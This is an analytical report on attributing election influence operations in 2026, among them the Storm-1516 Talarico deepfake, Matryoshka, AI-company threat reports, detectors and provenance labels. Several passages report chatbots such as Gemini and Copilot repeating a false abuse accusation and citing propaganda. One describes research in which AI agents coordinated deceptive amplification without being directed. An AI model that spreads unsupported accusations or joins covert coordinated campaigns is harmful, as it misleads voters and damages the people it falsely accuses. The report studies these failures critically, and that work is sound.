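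The most detailed account of how the video spread comes from Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, published in a partisan newsletter. Someone opened the X account in September and waited a month before using it. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. Shalev's headline also mentions Elon Musk's donations to a Republican Senate fund, which invites readers to connect the money with the video, though nothing published connects them. YAC News, an activist outlet with no sympathy for Republicans, acknowledges in *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) that no published evidence shows contact between the operation and any Republican body.

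### Recognising Storm-1516 in a day

Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, published its attribution on 21 October. According to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), Graphika had high confidence that Storm-1516 had made the videos and considered them very likely deepfakes. Graphika was right to rate these separately, since the evidence for each was different. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also attributed the videos to Storm-1516.

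Several published clues support them.

- The story closely followed the Walz hoax of October 2024, which also used a supposed former pupil.
- The account had a stolen identity and a short history, like the throwaway accounts in VIGINUM's report of 2025.
- Accounts that shared the new material had previously shared Storm-1516 videos, according to Darren Linvill of Clemson, whose comments MPR News carries.

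The resemblance to the Walz hoax is the weakest clue, because newspapers had described that hoax in detail and others could have copied it. The pattern Linvill found is harder to imitate, because an outsider would have to get the same accounts to spread the video. This is possible, since some account owners sell their posts. But a group of accounts that repeatedly shares one operation's new videos is good evidence of a common distributor, and the evidence is stronger if they shared this video within minutes.

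Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren had been following the operation since late 2023, so they already had a list of accounts to compare with the new ones, which explains much of the speed. As with VIGINUM's list, an old mistake in theirs could carry over to new attributions. The research groups also examined the same public posts, so their attributions are not fully independent.

The attribution links the Talarico video to a known set, but adds no evidence about who was paying for Storm-1516. The evidence linking Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence comes from earlier sanctions, leaks and press reports. Nobody has published evidence of a payment or an instruction for the video.

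Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, warned at a Senate hearing in May 2024 that deepfakes and commercial firms that launder foreign activity were making operations harder to attribute (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). In this case the deepfake hid the speaker, and the researchers traced the operation through the accounts that spread it.

A second video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed invented claims to Haya Akbik, who had interned for Brown several years earlier. She told the Associated Press that they were "completely made up". Hany Farid, a specialist in deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" but thought AI had probably generated the Talarico one. Linvill thought the same network had probably made both. YAC News describes a third video, against Troy Jackson in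 Maine, which, like the Brown video, laid a synthetic voice over a real local news broadcast. A doctored newscast and a talking-head video have little in common, so grouping them depends even more on who shared them.

### Matryoshka's celebrities and their bought audience

Another Russian network, Matryoshka, had been active for weeks by then. In early September the Bot Blocker project, which monitors pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. The clips appeared on X under the logos of real news organisations. French officials had caught the same network (spelled Matriochka in French) faking news reports before France's municipal elections in March.

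Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation into the audience for such posts. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, and hardly anyone liked or reposted it. Real audiences come across a popular post over several days, and some people respond to it, so this pattern suggests that somebody bought the views.

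The frozen counter helps investigators detect artificial distribution even when the account looks genuine. It does not identify the buyer, because anyone can pay for views on someone else's post. The buyer may have wanted X's ranking system to show the clip to real people, or may have wanted large numbers to report to a client, as the Social Design Agency did with its enormous comment totals.

The figures for the Talarico video need the same care:

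| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | Shalev | Views by Wednesday 21 October |
| More than 850,000 | The security company Alethea, speaking to the New York Times | Views within 24 hours |
| More than 1.3 million | NBC News, cited by Meduza | Views of one post, as of 23 October |

If these refer to the same post, its view count kept rising after the first hours, unlike Matryoshka's. A large real account had shared the video and copies were still circulating a week later, so some of the audience was certainly human, but nobody has published what share. Jessica Brandt writes in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that more than 850,000 "people" viewed it. The evidence doesn't establish that, because X counts bots and can count one user several times.

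Even an exact count of human viewers would not show whether a campaign affected the vote. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, adds that campaigns may target a broad subject such as aid to Ukraine, which leaves no particular race to check for an effect.

### Three attributions in eleven days

The government's record on attribution was worse in 2026 than in 2024, though the 2024 attributions also offered little evidence. In October 2024 an intelligence official told reporters that Russian actors had created the false accusations against Walz. Three days later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement about a video in which a man appeared to tear up ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. They issued another on 1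 November about a video of supposed Haitian immigrants who boasted of voting illegally in Georgia.

| Fake video | First appeared | First public attribution by a federal body |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation against Walz | Mid-October 2024 | 22 October 2024, at a press briefing |
| Ballots torn up in Pennsylvania | 24 October 2024 | 25 October 2024, joint statement |
| "Haitian voters" in Georgia | 31 October 2024 | 1 November 2024, joint statement |
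| Accusation against Talarico | 20 October 2026 | None reported by early December 2026 |
| Altered newscast about Brown | October 2026 | None reported by early December 2026 |

The joint statements named "Russian actors" or "Russian influence actors", which attributed the activity to a foreign actor but did not identify who operated the network or paid for it. The agencies cited the information available to them and the earlier behaviour of Russian operations. They did not publish the accounts involved or any technical data, or state a confidence level, so anyone who distrusted the government in October 2024 had no way to check its finding.

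The statements were still valuable because they came from agencies that could read intercepted messages and would face consequences for being wrong. They also reached the public before polling day. County officials in Pennsylvania had already shown that the ballots in the first video were fake, so the agencies only had to say where the video came from.

### What the classified report could have covered

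According to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), The New York Times reported on 18 September that Russia had begun online operations aimed at the midterms, some of them using AI, and that American intelligence was following them. The newspaper relied on classified assessments, officials and researchers.

On 21 October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, told reporters about a classified report they had just received. They described Russian disinformation against Democrats, more selective Chinese efforts (often in local races), and Iranian activity. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Himes also listed North Korea. Both men stressed that no country seemed to be trying to hack voting systems or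 change votes.

This was probably not official confirmation that Russia made the Talarico video, though many readers will have taken it that way. Warner and Himes received the report on Tuesday 20 October, according to NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump* (2026). The video went up that same morning, so analysts could hardly have assessed it in time. *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026) makes clear that Warner was referring to news reports of fake advertisements when he mentioned Talarico and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. American campaigns were running their own AI-made advertisements that autumn, so the phrase "fake advertisements" does not imply a foreign source.

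The headline on Meduza's article similarly goes beyond the evidence in the article, placing the celebrity deepfakes beside the statement that US intelligence blames Russia for them. In the article, Bot Blocker attributes those clips to Matryoshka, and the lawmakers speak only of Russian AI disinformation in general. The classified report quite possibly covers Matryoshka, but the members of Congress who read it did not say so.

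Accounts of the motive also differ. Warner described Russia as "going after Democrats". People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russian actors were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, and Politico reported that Warner and Himes thought pro-Ukrainian Republicans could be targets as well. Either motive would lead to much the same videos in a year when Democrats are Ukraine's main supporters in Congress. But punishing Ukraine's supporters is a different aim from electing Republicans, and the long dispute over the word "aspired" in the January 2017 assessment shows how much such distinctions can matter. Warner and Himes both hedged on how directly the Kremlin had been involved.

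The politicians who named Russia belonged to the party under attack, which gave sceptics an easy reason to discount them. Canada had left such warnings to civil servants to avoid this problem, and in 2024 the American agencies had issued their own. In 2026 the agencies were silent, so the public heard about the intelligence from politicians who benefited from it.

### The official reply, and a law about reports

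As far as press reports show, no federal agency formally attributed the Talarico video to Russia before 3 November or in the month after. CISA did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the videos, and ODNI did not immediately reply to Reuters or NPR. Lauren Bis, a White House spokeswoman, said in a statement to NPR and Bloomberg that the administration was taking "decisive action to protect our elections" by prosecuting election crimes, securing infrastructure and protecting voters from fraud. The statement neither confirmed nor disputed that Russia was running a campaign.

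A formal finding may still come. American agencies released their declassified assessment of the 2022 midterms only in December 2023.

The law also requires reports to Congress on foreign interference 120, 60 and 30 days before an election, which for the midterms meant 6 July, 4 September and 4 October. Himes told reporters that the lawmakers had not received the reports. The first deadline was missed before Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could have taken office, since his confirmation hearing was on 15 July. The lawmakers credited him with supplying a classified summary when he arrived, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, reports that their access had improved under him.

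Warner and Himes worried as much about a false attribution as about a missing one. They thought President Trump might claim foreign interference to contest the results or even seize ballot boxes, and they asked Clayton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, to be reachable on election day. Himes said he would go on television to say he had received no such briefing if Trump announced an Iranian operation. When asked that month whether he would accept the result, Trump replied, "Of course I will, but we don't want cheating."

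Himes's plan shows how weak the checks are when evidence stays secret. A member of Congress could say he had seen no intelligence supporting the president's claim, but he could not publish the intelligence that contradicted it. Voters would have had to choose between two politicians' accounts of documents they could not read. An attribution is easier to challenge when it is published with its grounds, whichever party it benefits.

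### The offices that used to speak

The three bodies that issued the 2024 statements still exist, but the government has removed much of what they had built for this work. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. That month CISA put on leave employees who had worked on election disinformation, and in March it stopped funding a centre through which state and local election offices shared warnings. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the agencies' assessments of foreign campaigns.

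People interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening by October 2026. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak, "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down." Schafer's field depends on governments taking the subject seriously, and Brandt once directed the centre that Gabbard closed, so neither is a neutral witness, though the closures are not in dispute.

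The administration argues that these offices curtailed free speech. A stated aim of Bondi's order was to end the risk of further "weaponization", and Gabbard argued that other parts of the intelligence community already did the centre's work and that the previous administration had used the centre to justify suppressing opponents. One real episode behind the complaint occurred in 2020, when Facebook limited the spread of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop after the FBI had warned the company to expect a Russian operation. The story was not Russian disinformation, and Mark Zuckerberg later said that Facebook should not have demoted it. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a broader case about official pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

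This is a good argument for limiting what officials may say to platforms in private, but a much weaker one against public attribution. In their 2024 joint statements, the agencies told everyone the same thing at the same time about videos that particular people had fabricated. They did not order anyone to delete anything, so Americans who had shared the videos could keep sharing them. An administration that feared hidden pressure could have ended private contact with platforms and continued to issue public statements.

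The principle has also been applied unevenly. Trump used a prime-time address in the summer of 2026 to accuse China of interfering in the 2020 election, and he has repeatedly rejected his own agencies' findings about Russia in 2016. He was also easing sanctions on Russia in the weeks before the midterms. Any of this might explain the silence over the Talarico video, but no published document shows that it does.

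The US government seems to have lost any office whose job was to turn a classified assessment into a public statement within a day. Lost expertise does not fully explain the problem, because analysts were still producing these assessments and were apparently confident enough to brief Congress on who was doing what. Britain had a similar problem after 2016, when each agency thought the subject belonged to another.

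### What chatbots repeated the next morning

On the morning of 21 October, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, Brandt reports. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, citing sources that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft, which in September had announced safeguards for the midterms, did not respond to NewsGuard.

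A fake video did accuse Talarico, so a good answer would have mentioned the video and explained that no reliable source supported its claim. An answer that repeated the accusation without that context presented an anonymous post as if it were as reliable as a reference work. NewsGuard's test does not show how many voters asked the question.

Brandt explains the failure as a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. News organisations published little about the video on its first day, partly because careful editors avoid repeating an unsupported accusation of child abuse. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no established outlet reporting the claim. That left the posts as almost the only material on the subject. This could have happened without Storm-1516 planning it, and Brandt thinks it is unclear whether the group did. Other Russian actors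 have deliberately targeted chatbots. Drozdiak describes a test in which the British laboratory CASM Technology found that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

Chatbots do better with older falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, also found that chatbots consistently rejected familiar conspiracy theories about elections. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.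 A voter who uploaded the Talarico video and asked whether it was real would probably have got little help.

These results are a reason to use the first day to publish a denial, before anyone knows who made the fake. Graphika's attribution and the joint statements of 2024 were quick by earlier standards, but each came about a day after the video, when a chatbot may already have repeated the claim. Lewis could say that he was not the man in the video without any intelligence about who made it, and a reporter could get that denial by phoning him.

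Attribution can follow a few hours later, but it must be public to give readers a reason to distrust the next video from the same accounts. A search engine can index a short statement on a government website within minutes, and a chatbot can then cite it, but neither can use a classified report.

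## How AI-generated content changes the evidence

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, makes a campaign's content easier to write and vary, so clues in the content are becoming less useful. Operators still have to open accounts, rent servers and pay people, and AI has much less effect on the traces this leaves. Researchers could trace the deepfake about James Talarico, for example, through the past activity of the accounts that spread it, without knowing who had scripted it. AI has also given investigators a source they did not have in 2016, because the companies that run AI services can see what their customers typed.

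### Clues in words and pictures

Investigators can often trace a fake identity to material its makers stole, such as a photograph, but an AI-generated portrait has no original to find. Dozens of articles, many of them praising Russia, appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) states that Norwegian research records contain no trace of him, and that his portrait also appears on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian website.

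Repeated text is also becoming less useful as evidence. An analyst can search for a sentence and find every account that posted it, but AI can reword a message for each account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes about 70 fake news sites that rewrote real stories in opposite political directions for different audiences. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, with the tone adjusted for each region. The articles appeared within three minutes of one another, and rewording would not have hidden that timing.

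Language mistakes still turn up, though less often where operators use AI. The people promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of their origin. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) points to an article on the institute's website about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. ChatGPT had not written the article, which was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language. Such mistakes are still evidence of origin, though a forger could plant them, but their absence is now very weak evidence of a native writer.

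The best measurement of AI's effect on a real propaganda site concerns DCWeekly, the fake Washington news site that researchers traced to John Mark Dougan. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI tools. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is a before-and-after comparison of a single site, so extra money or staff may explain part of the increase. Still, investigators can no longer estimate the size of a site's staff from the number of articles it publishes.

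Using AI also introduces new kinds of mistakes. Recorded Future reported in 2024 that some articles on Dougan's CopyCop sites still contained the operators' instructions to the AI tool, including one to take a conservative stance against the Macron government's policies. These instructions directly revealed the operators' intention, which readers would have to infer from an ordinary slanted article.

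### Servers, payments and timing

Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Using AI to vary the articles and generate faces did not affect most of the published evidence. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all were hosted behind a single deployment. Most of the 250 or so X accounts that commented on the articles were created in June and July of that year.

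Payments also remain useful as evidence, because AI can produce a convincing invoice but cannot put a transfer into a bank's records. Forged payment documents are a greater risk when they reach investigators through a leak, since nobody can compare them with the bank's copy.

Timing is less reliable evidence of automation. In an influence-for-hire case that Anthropic exposed in 2025, Claude helped decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts, according to Candid.Technology. Such software can imitate the timing of human activity better than a fixed schedule can.

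*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without a person directing each post. In a simulated social network, ten agents ran a campaign among forty agents that played ordinary users. Once the ten knew which other agents shared their goal, they amplified one another's posts and converged on the same themes, coordinating almost as closely as when the researchers had them agree on a joint strategy. The simulation contained no people, so it cannot show how voters would respond. It suggests, however, that a network could produce the dense mutual amplification that analysts look for without the kind of detailed orders that prosecutors found at the Internet Research Agency.

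In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, the preprint of a paper published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of AI agents could coordinate autonomously, infiltrate communities and create a false impression of consensus. They describe a risk and do not document a swarm operating in an election. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder and Badji (2026) wrote in October that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of invented people, which is what AI companies have mostly reported so far.

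### What detectors can establish

A detector is a program that estimates whether AI produced a text, image or recording. Dugan and colleagues (2024) tested twelve text detectors on RAID, a collection of more than six million generated texts, and found that they often failed on altered text and on the output of unfamiliar models. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as AI-written. This error is a particular problem for anyone looking for foreigners who pose as locals, because innocent immigrants are the people most likely to be misclassified.

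Text detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. But many campaigns consist of comments a sentence or two long, which give a detector little text to analyze. As with bot detection, even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most of the material is genuine.

Chandra and colleagues (2025) assembled Deepfake-Eval-2024 from material that had circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video. By a standard measure of accuracy, openly available detectors did 50% worse on the videos than on older academic tests, 48% worse on audio and 45% worse on images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in late 2026. Still, a detector's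 score on its maker's test material probably does not predict how well it will do on a clip from an election.

Even a correct score leaves an inquiry to find out who made the video and who paid for it, as in the Talarico case.

### AI companies as witnesses

An AI company may see a campaign being planned, while a social media company usually first sees it when its posts go online. But Anthropic's investigators acknowledge that they lose sight of an operation once it goes live, and then depend on public posts, other companies' data and press reports.

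Conversations with a chatbot can contain evidence about a campaign's sponsor that social media posts almost never do. The users of three Iranian accounts hid their location from Anthropic with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Official branding in their documents and public information about the people involved supported these details. Anthropic named three state propaganda bodies, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization. In another case, a user wrote a standing instruction file for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked that campaign to Emirati government officials with high confidence.

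OpenAI's February 2026 report contains the most instructive case. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI's investigators found a small number of uses of it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October.

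The match between a private report and public posts is strong evidence that the user knew about a real campaign from the inside. It is weaker evidence for the wider claims in the user's reports, such as hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, because employees exaggerate to their managers. OpenAI confirmed a few of the other operations the user described. It did not publish how it connected the user to law enforcement.

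Reports to managers also exposed a Russian operation in Latin America. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, writes that operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses, which revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, names the operation "Dark Clark". The operators controlled a supposed research centre through an invented identity and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

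Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI saw possible connections between a campaign and Politology, reportedly a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not attribute the campaign to the group. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked a different case to Politology more definitely. That case involved a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic, and the research project All Eyes on Wagner had supplied the tip and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Both companies probably had detailed logs, but only Anthropic had outside help identifying the users.

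AI companies that report on influence campaigns have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. A second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI connected it to a network that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI uses a lot of data-centre capacity, so it was reporting on criticism of its own industry. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting a legitimate debate, and it found almost no engagement with their posts. Americans who object to a data centre near their town do not become part of a Chinese campaign when some Chinese accounts agree with them.

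| Report | Operation | Whom the company identified | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Harassment of Chinese dissidents; smears against Takaichi | A user associated with Chinese law enforcement | The user's name and office |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Posts about American data centres | Probably staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | The company's and clients' names |
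| OpenAI, August 2026 | The International Burke Institute | Operators very likely in Russia | Their employer; the role of several people in Israel |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | The research centre in Latin America | Russian operators | Whether they worked for Politology |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, France | The customers |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Voter targeting and some 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Istanbul | The client |
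| Anthropic, September 2026 | Pro-government posts in Kenya | One user, probably local | The user's name and any sponsor |

In commercial cases, investigators often still cannot trace a campaign past the operator to whoever ordered it. In Malaysia, Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. That does not show that the prime minister or anyone close to him ordered them, since a seller might want to demonstrate the product on a famous account.

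Outsiders can check part of this evidence. Both companies reproduce posts, and Anthropic lists domains, account names and the shared deployment identifier that ties the LKM sites together, so a researcher can confirm that a network existed. Outsiders cannot normally read the prompts or account details, just as they cannot normally read social media companies' logs. Companies also pass tips to one another. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, and a lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of the Godsin articles, so two companies that agree may have started from the same information.

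An operator who runs an AI model on their own computers leaves no log with any company. The user who reported on the Takaichi campaign described local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the campaign's public posts do not seem to have come from ChatGPT. Threat reports therefore cover the operators who chose an American service, and they can't be used to estimate how many others exist.

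Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for material confined to one community on one platform, to category six. OpenAI rated the two campaigns it reported in October 2026 at 4 and 5, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. A high rating means that the material spread, but it does not measure whether opinions changed. AI does not seem to explain the spread. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

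### GoLaxy's own documents

Leaked files can show what a company sells before anyone detects a sale. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University, revealed a cache of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* archives the files. They run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which reports an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei.

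GoLaxy advertises itself as a firm that analyses public sentiment. According to the New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company claims in the documents that it can use AI to shape opinion for the Chinese government and aim messages at individual users, through what it calls the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

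The files are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell and to whom. The researchers concluded that GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to Defense One (2025), but the company told the New York Times that it had done no work on elections. A profile of a senator does not show that anyone sent messages to that senator's voters. Benson was "very skeptical" when he first saw the papers, The Record reports. To attribute a particular network to GoLaxy, an investigator would need to connect its accounts to the company's servers, staff or contracts, as Meta did with the Social Design Agency and as that agency's leaked files later did.

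It is also unclear how much control the Chinese state has over GoLaxy. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and the documents describe work with senior party, military and intelligence bodies. However, Defense One reports that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) lists GoLaxy among several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Any of these firms could therefore be running a given campaign that serves Beijing's interests.

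### Domestic campaigns use AI too

AI-made content is a poor sign of foreign origin, because domestic campaigns use it openly and on a large scale. The journalism site Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, according to a count by the Poynter Institute, American campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Undisclosed use is also a poor sign of foreign origin. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which carried no disclosure.

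*Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India, found that Indian political consultants and advertisers often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risk and partly because they wanted to persuade people and did not need to deceive them. Two of Anthropic's nine cases seem to have been domestic. In one, a Kenyan user applied the same template to retail brands, which suggests an ordinary marketing business. In the other, one person in rural Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 fake headlines supporting the Awami League, and Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

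Foreign operators use AI as well. Graphika studied nine long-running influence operations in 2025 and found that all of them had adopted it, according to *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (NBC News, 2025). But AI use is strong evidence of foreign origin only if it is much rarer in domestic campaigns. Suppose 10% of a set of covert campaigns are foreign, and 95% of the foreign ones use AI. If 5% of the domestic ones also use it, finding AI content raises the chance of foreign origin from 10% to 68%. If 70% of them do, the chance rises only to 13%. These percentages are invented, but the shift from the first case to the second is roughly what has happened since 2022.

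Identifying the AI tool does little to show who ran a campaign. VIGINUM found images made with Google's Gemini on the Rokh Solis sites, but people in most countries can use Gemini. An image would become strong evidence if Google could match it to an account and a court obtained the account's details.

### More suspects, less time

In 2016 the volume of posts about American politics suggested that an organisation was behind them, and the Internet Research Agency did have a large staff. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, using 29 Claude accounts and a script that produced headlines, stories and image prompts in fixed batches. Anthropic's investigators write that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind a hacking operation, and the same seems true of scale in influence campaigns. A government that would once have suspected a few foreign states now also has to consider contractors,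 parties, activists and individuals.

Tracing a network takes time that investigators don't have during an election. VIGINUM takes far longer to trace an unfamiliar network than a known one, and cheap tools will probably produce more unfamiliar ones. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak that his main concern was how easily AI agents could run a campaign from reconnaissance to distribution. American officials feared that foreign operators would use ChatGPT and Claude to interfere in the 2026 midterms, though it was unclear whether any were doing so.

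Even good evidence from AI companies tends to arrive late. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to prepare articles and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the country's election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic published the case a year later. The company says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, so officials may learn of an operation sooner than voters do. An inquiry that suspects AI use has good reason to ask providers in its first days to preserve their logs, because they may not keep them indefinitely.

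AI also makes it easier to frame someone. A forger who knows no Russian can now write fluent Russian documents, and anyone can imitate the style of a group whose videos VIGINUM has catalogued. Officials who blame a country because a campaign resembles its earlier work are therefore more likely to be wrong than they were in 2018, when Facebook declined to attribute a network on resemblance alone. Prompts are harder to fake, because a forger would have to convincingly simulate weeks of office work in prompts that might never be read. That protection will weaken as operators learn from the threat reports that prompts do get read.

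### Real footage and provenance labels

Good fakes make it easier to deny genuine recordings. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport, although journalists and attendees had recorded the crowd from many angles. Lawyers call the benefit that politicians gain from such denials the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested for it in experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate the spread of convincing AI video, so false denials of video may work better now.

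Provenance labels are supposed to show where a file came from. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record that can state which camera or program made the file and what edits followed. The signature is cryptographic, so software can detect later changes to the file or the record. A valid label can prove that a particular device or service issued a file, which is useful to a photographer whom a politician accuses of fakery. Some AI companies also mark the images and videos their tools produce with an invisible watermark that their own software can recognise.

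A missing label does not show whether a file is AI-generated, because most cameras do not add labels and many platforms remove them when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a note in the description. A label from an AI service shows that somebody used that service, but an investigator still has to ask the company who it was.

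A provenance label doesn't show whether a recorded scene was staged. Storm-1516 probably hired amateur actors for many of its videos, and a phone with Content Credentials would have correctly certified each performance as an unaltered recording of a real person.
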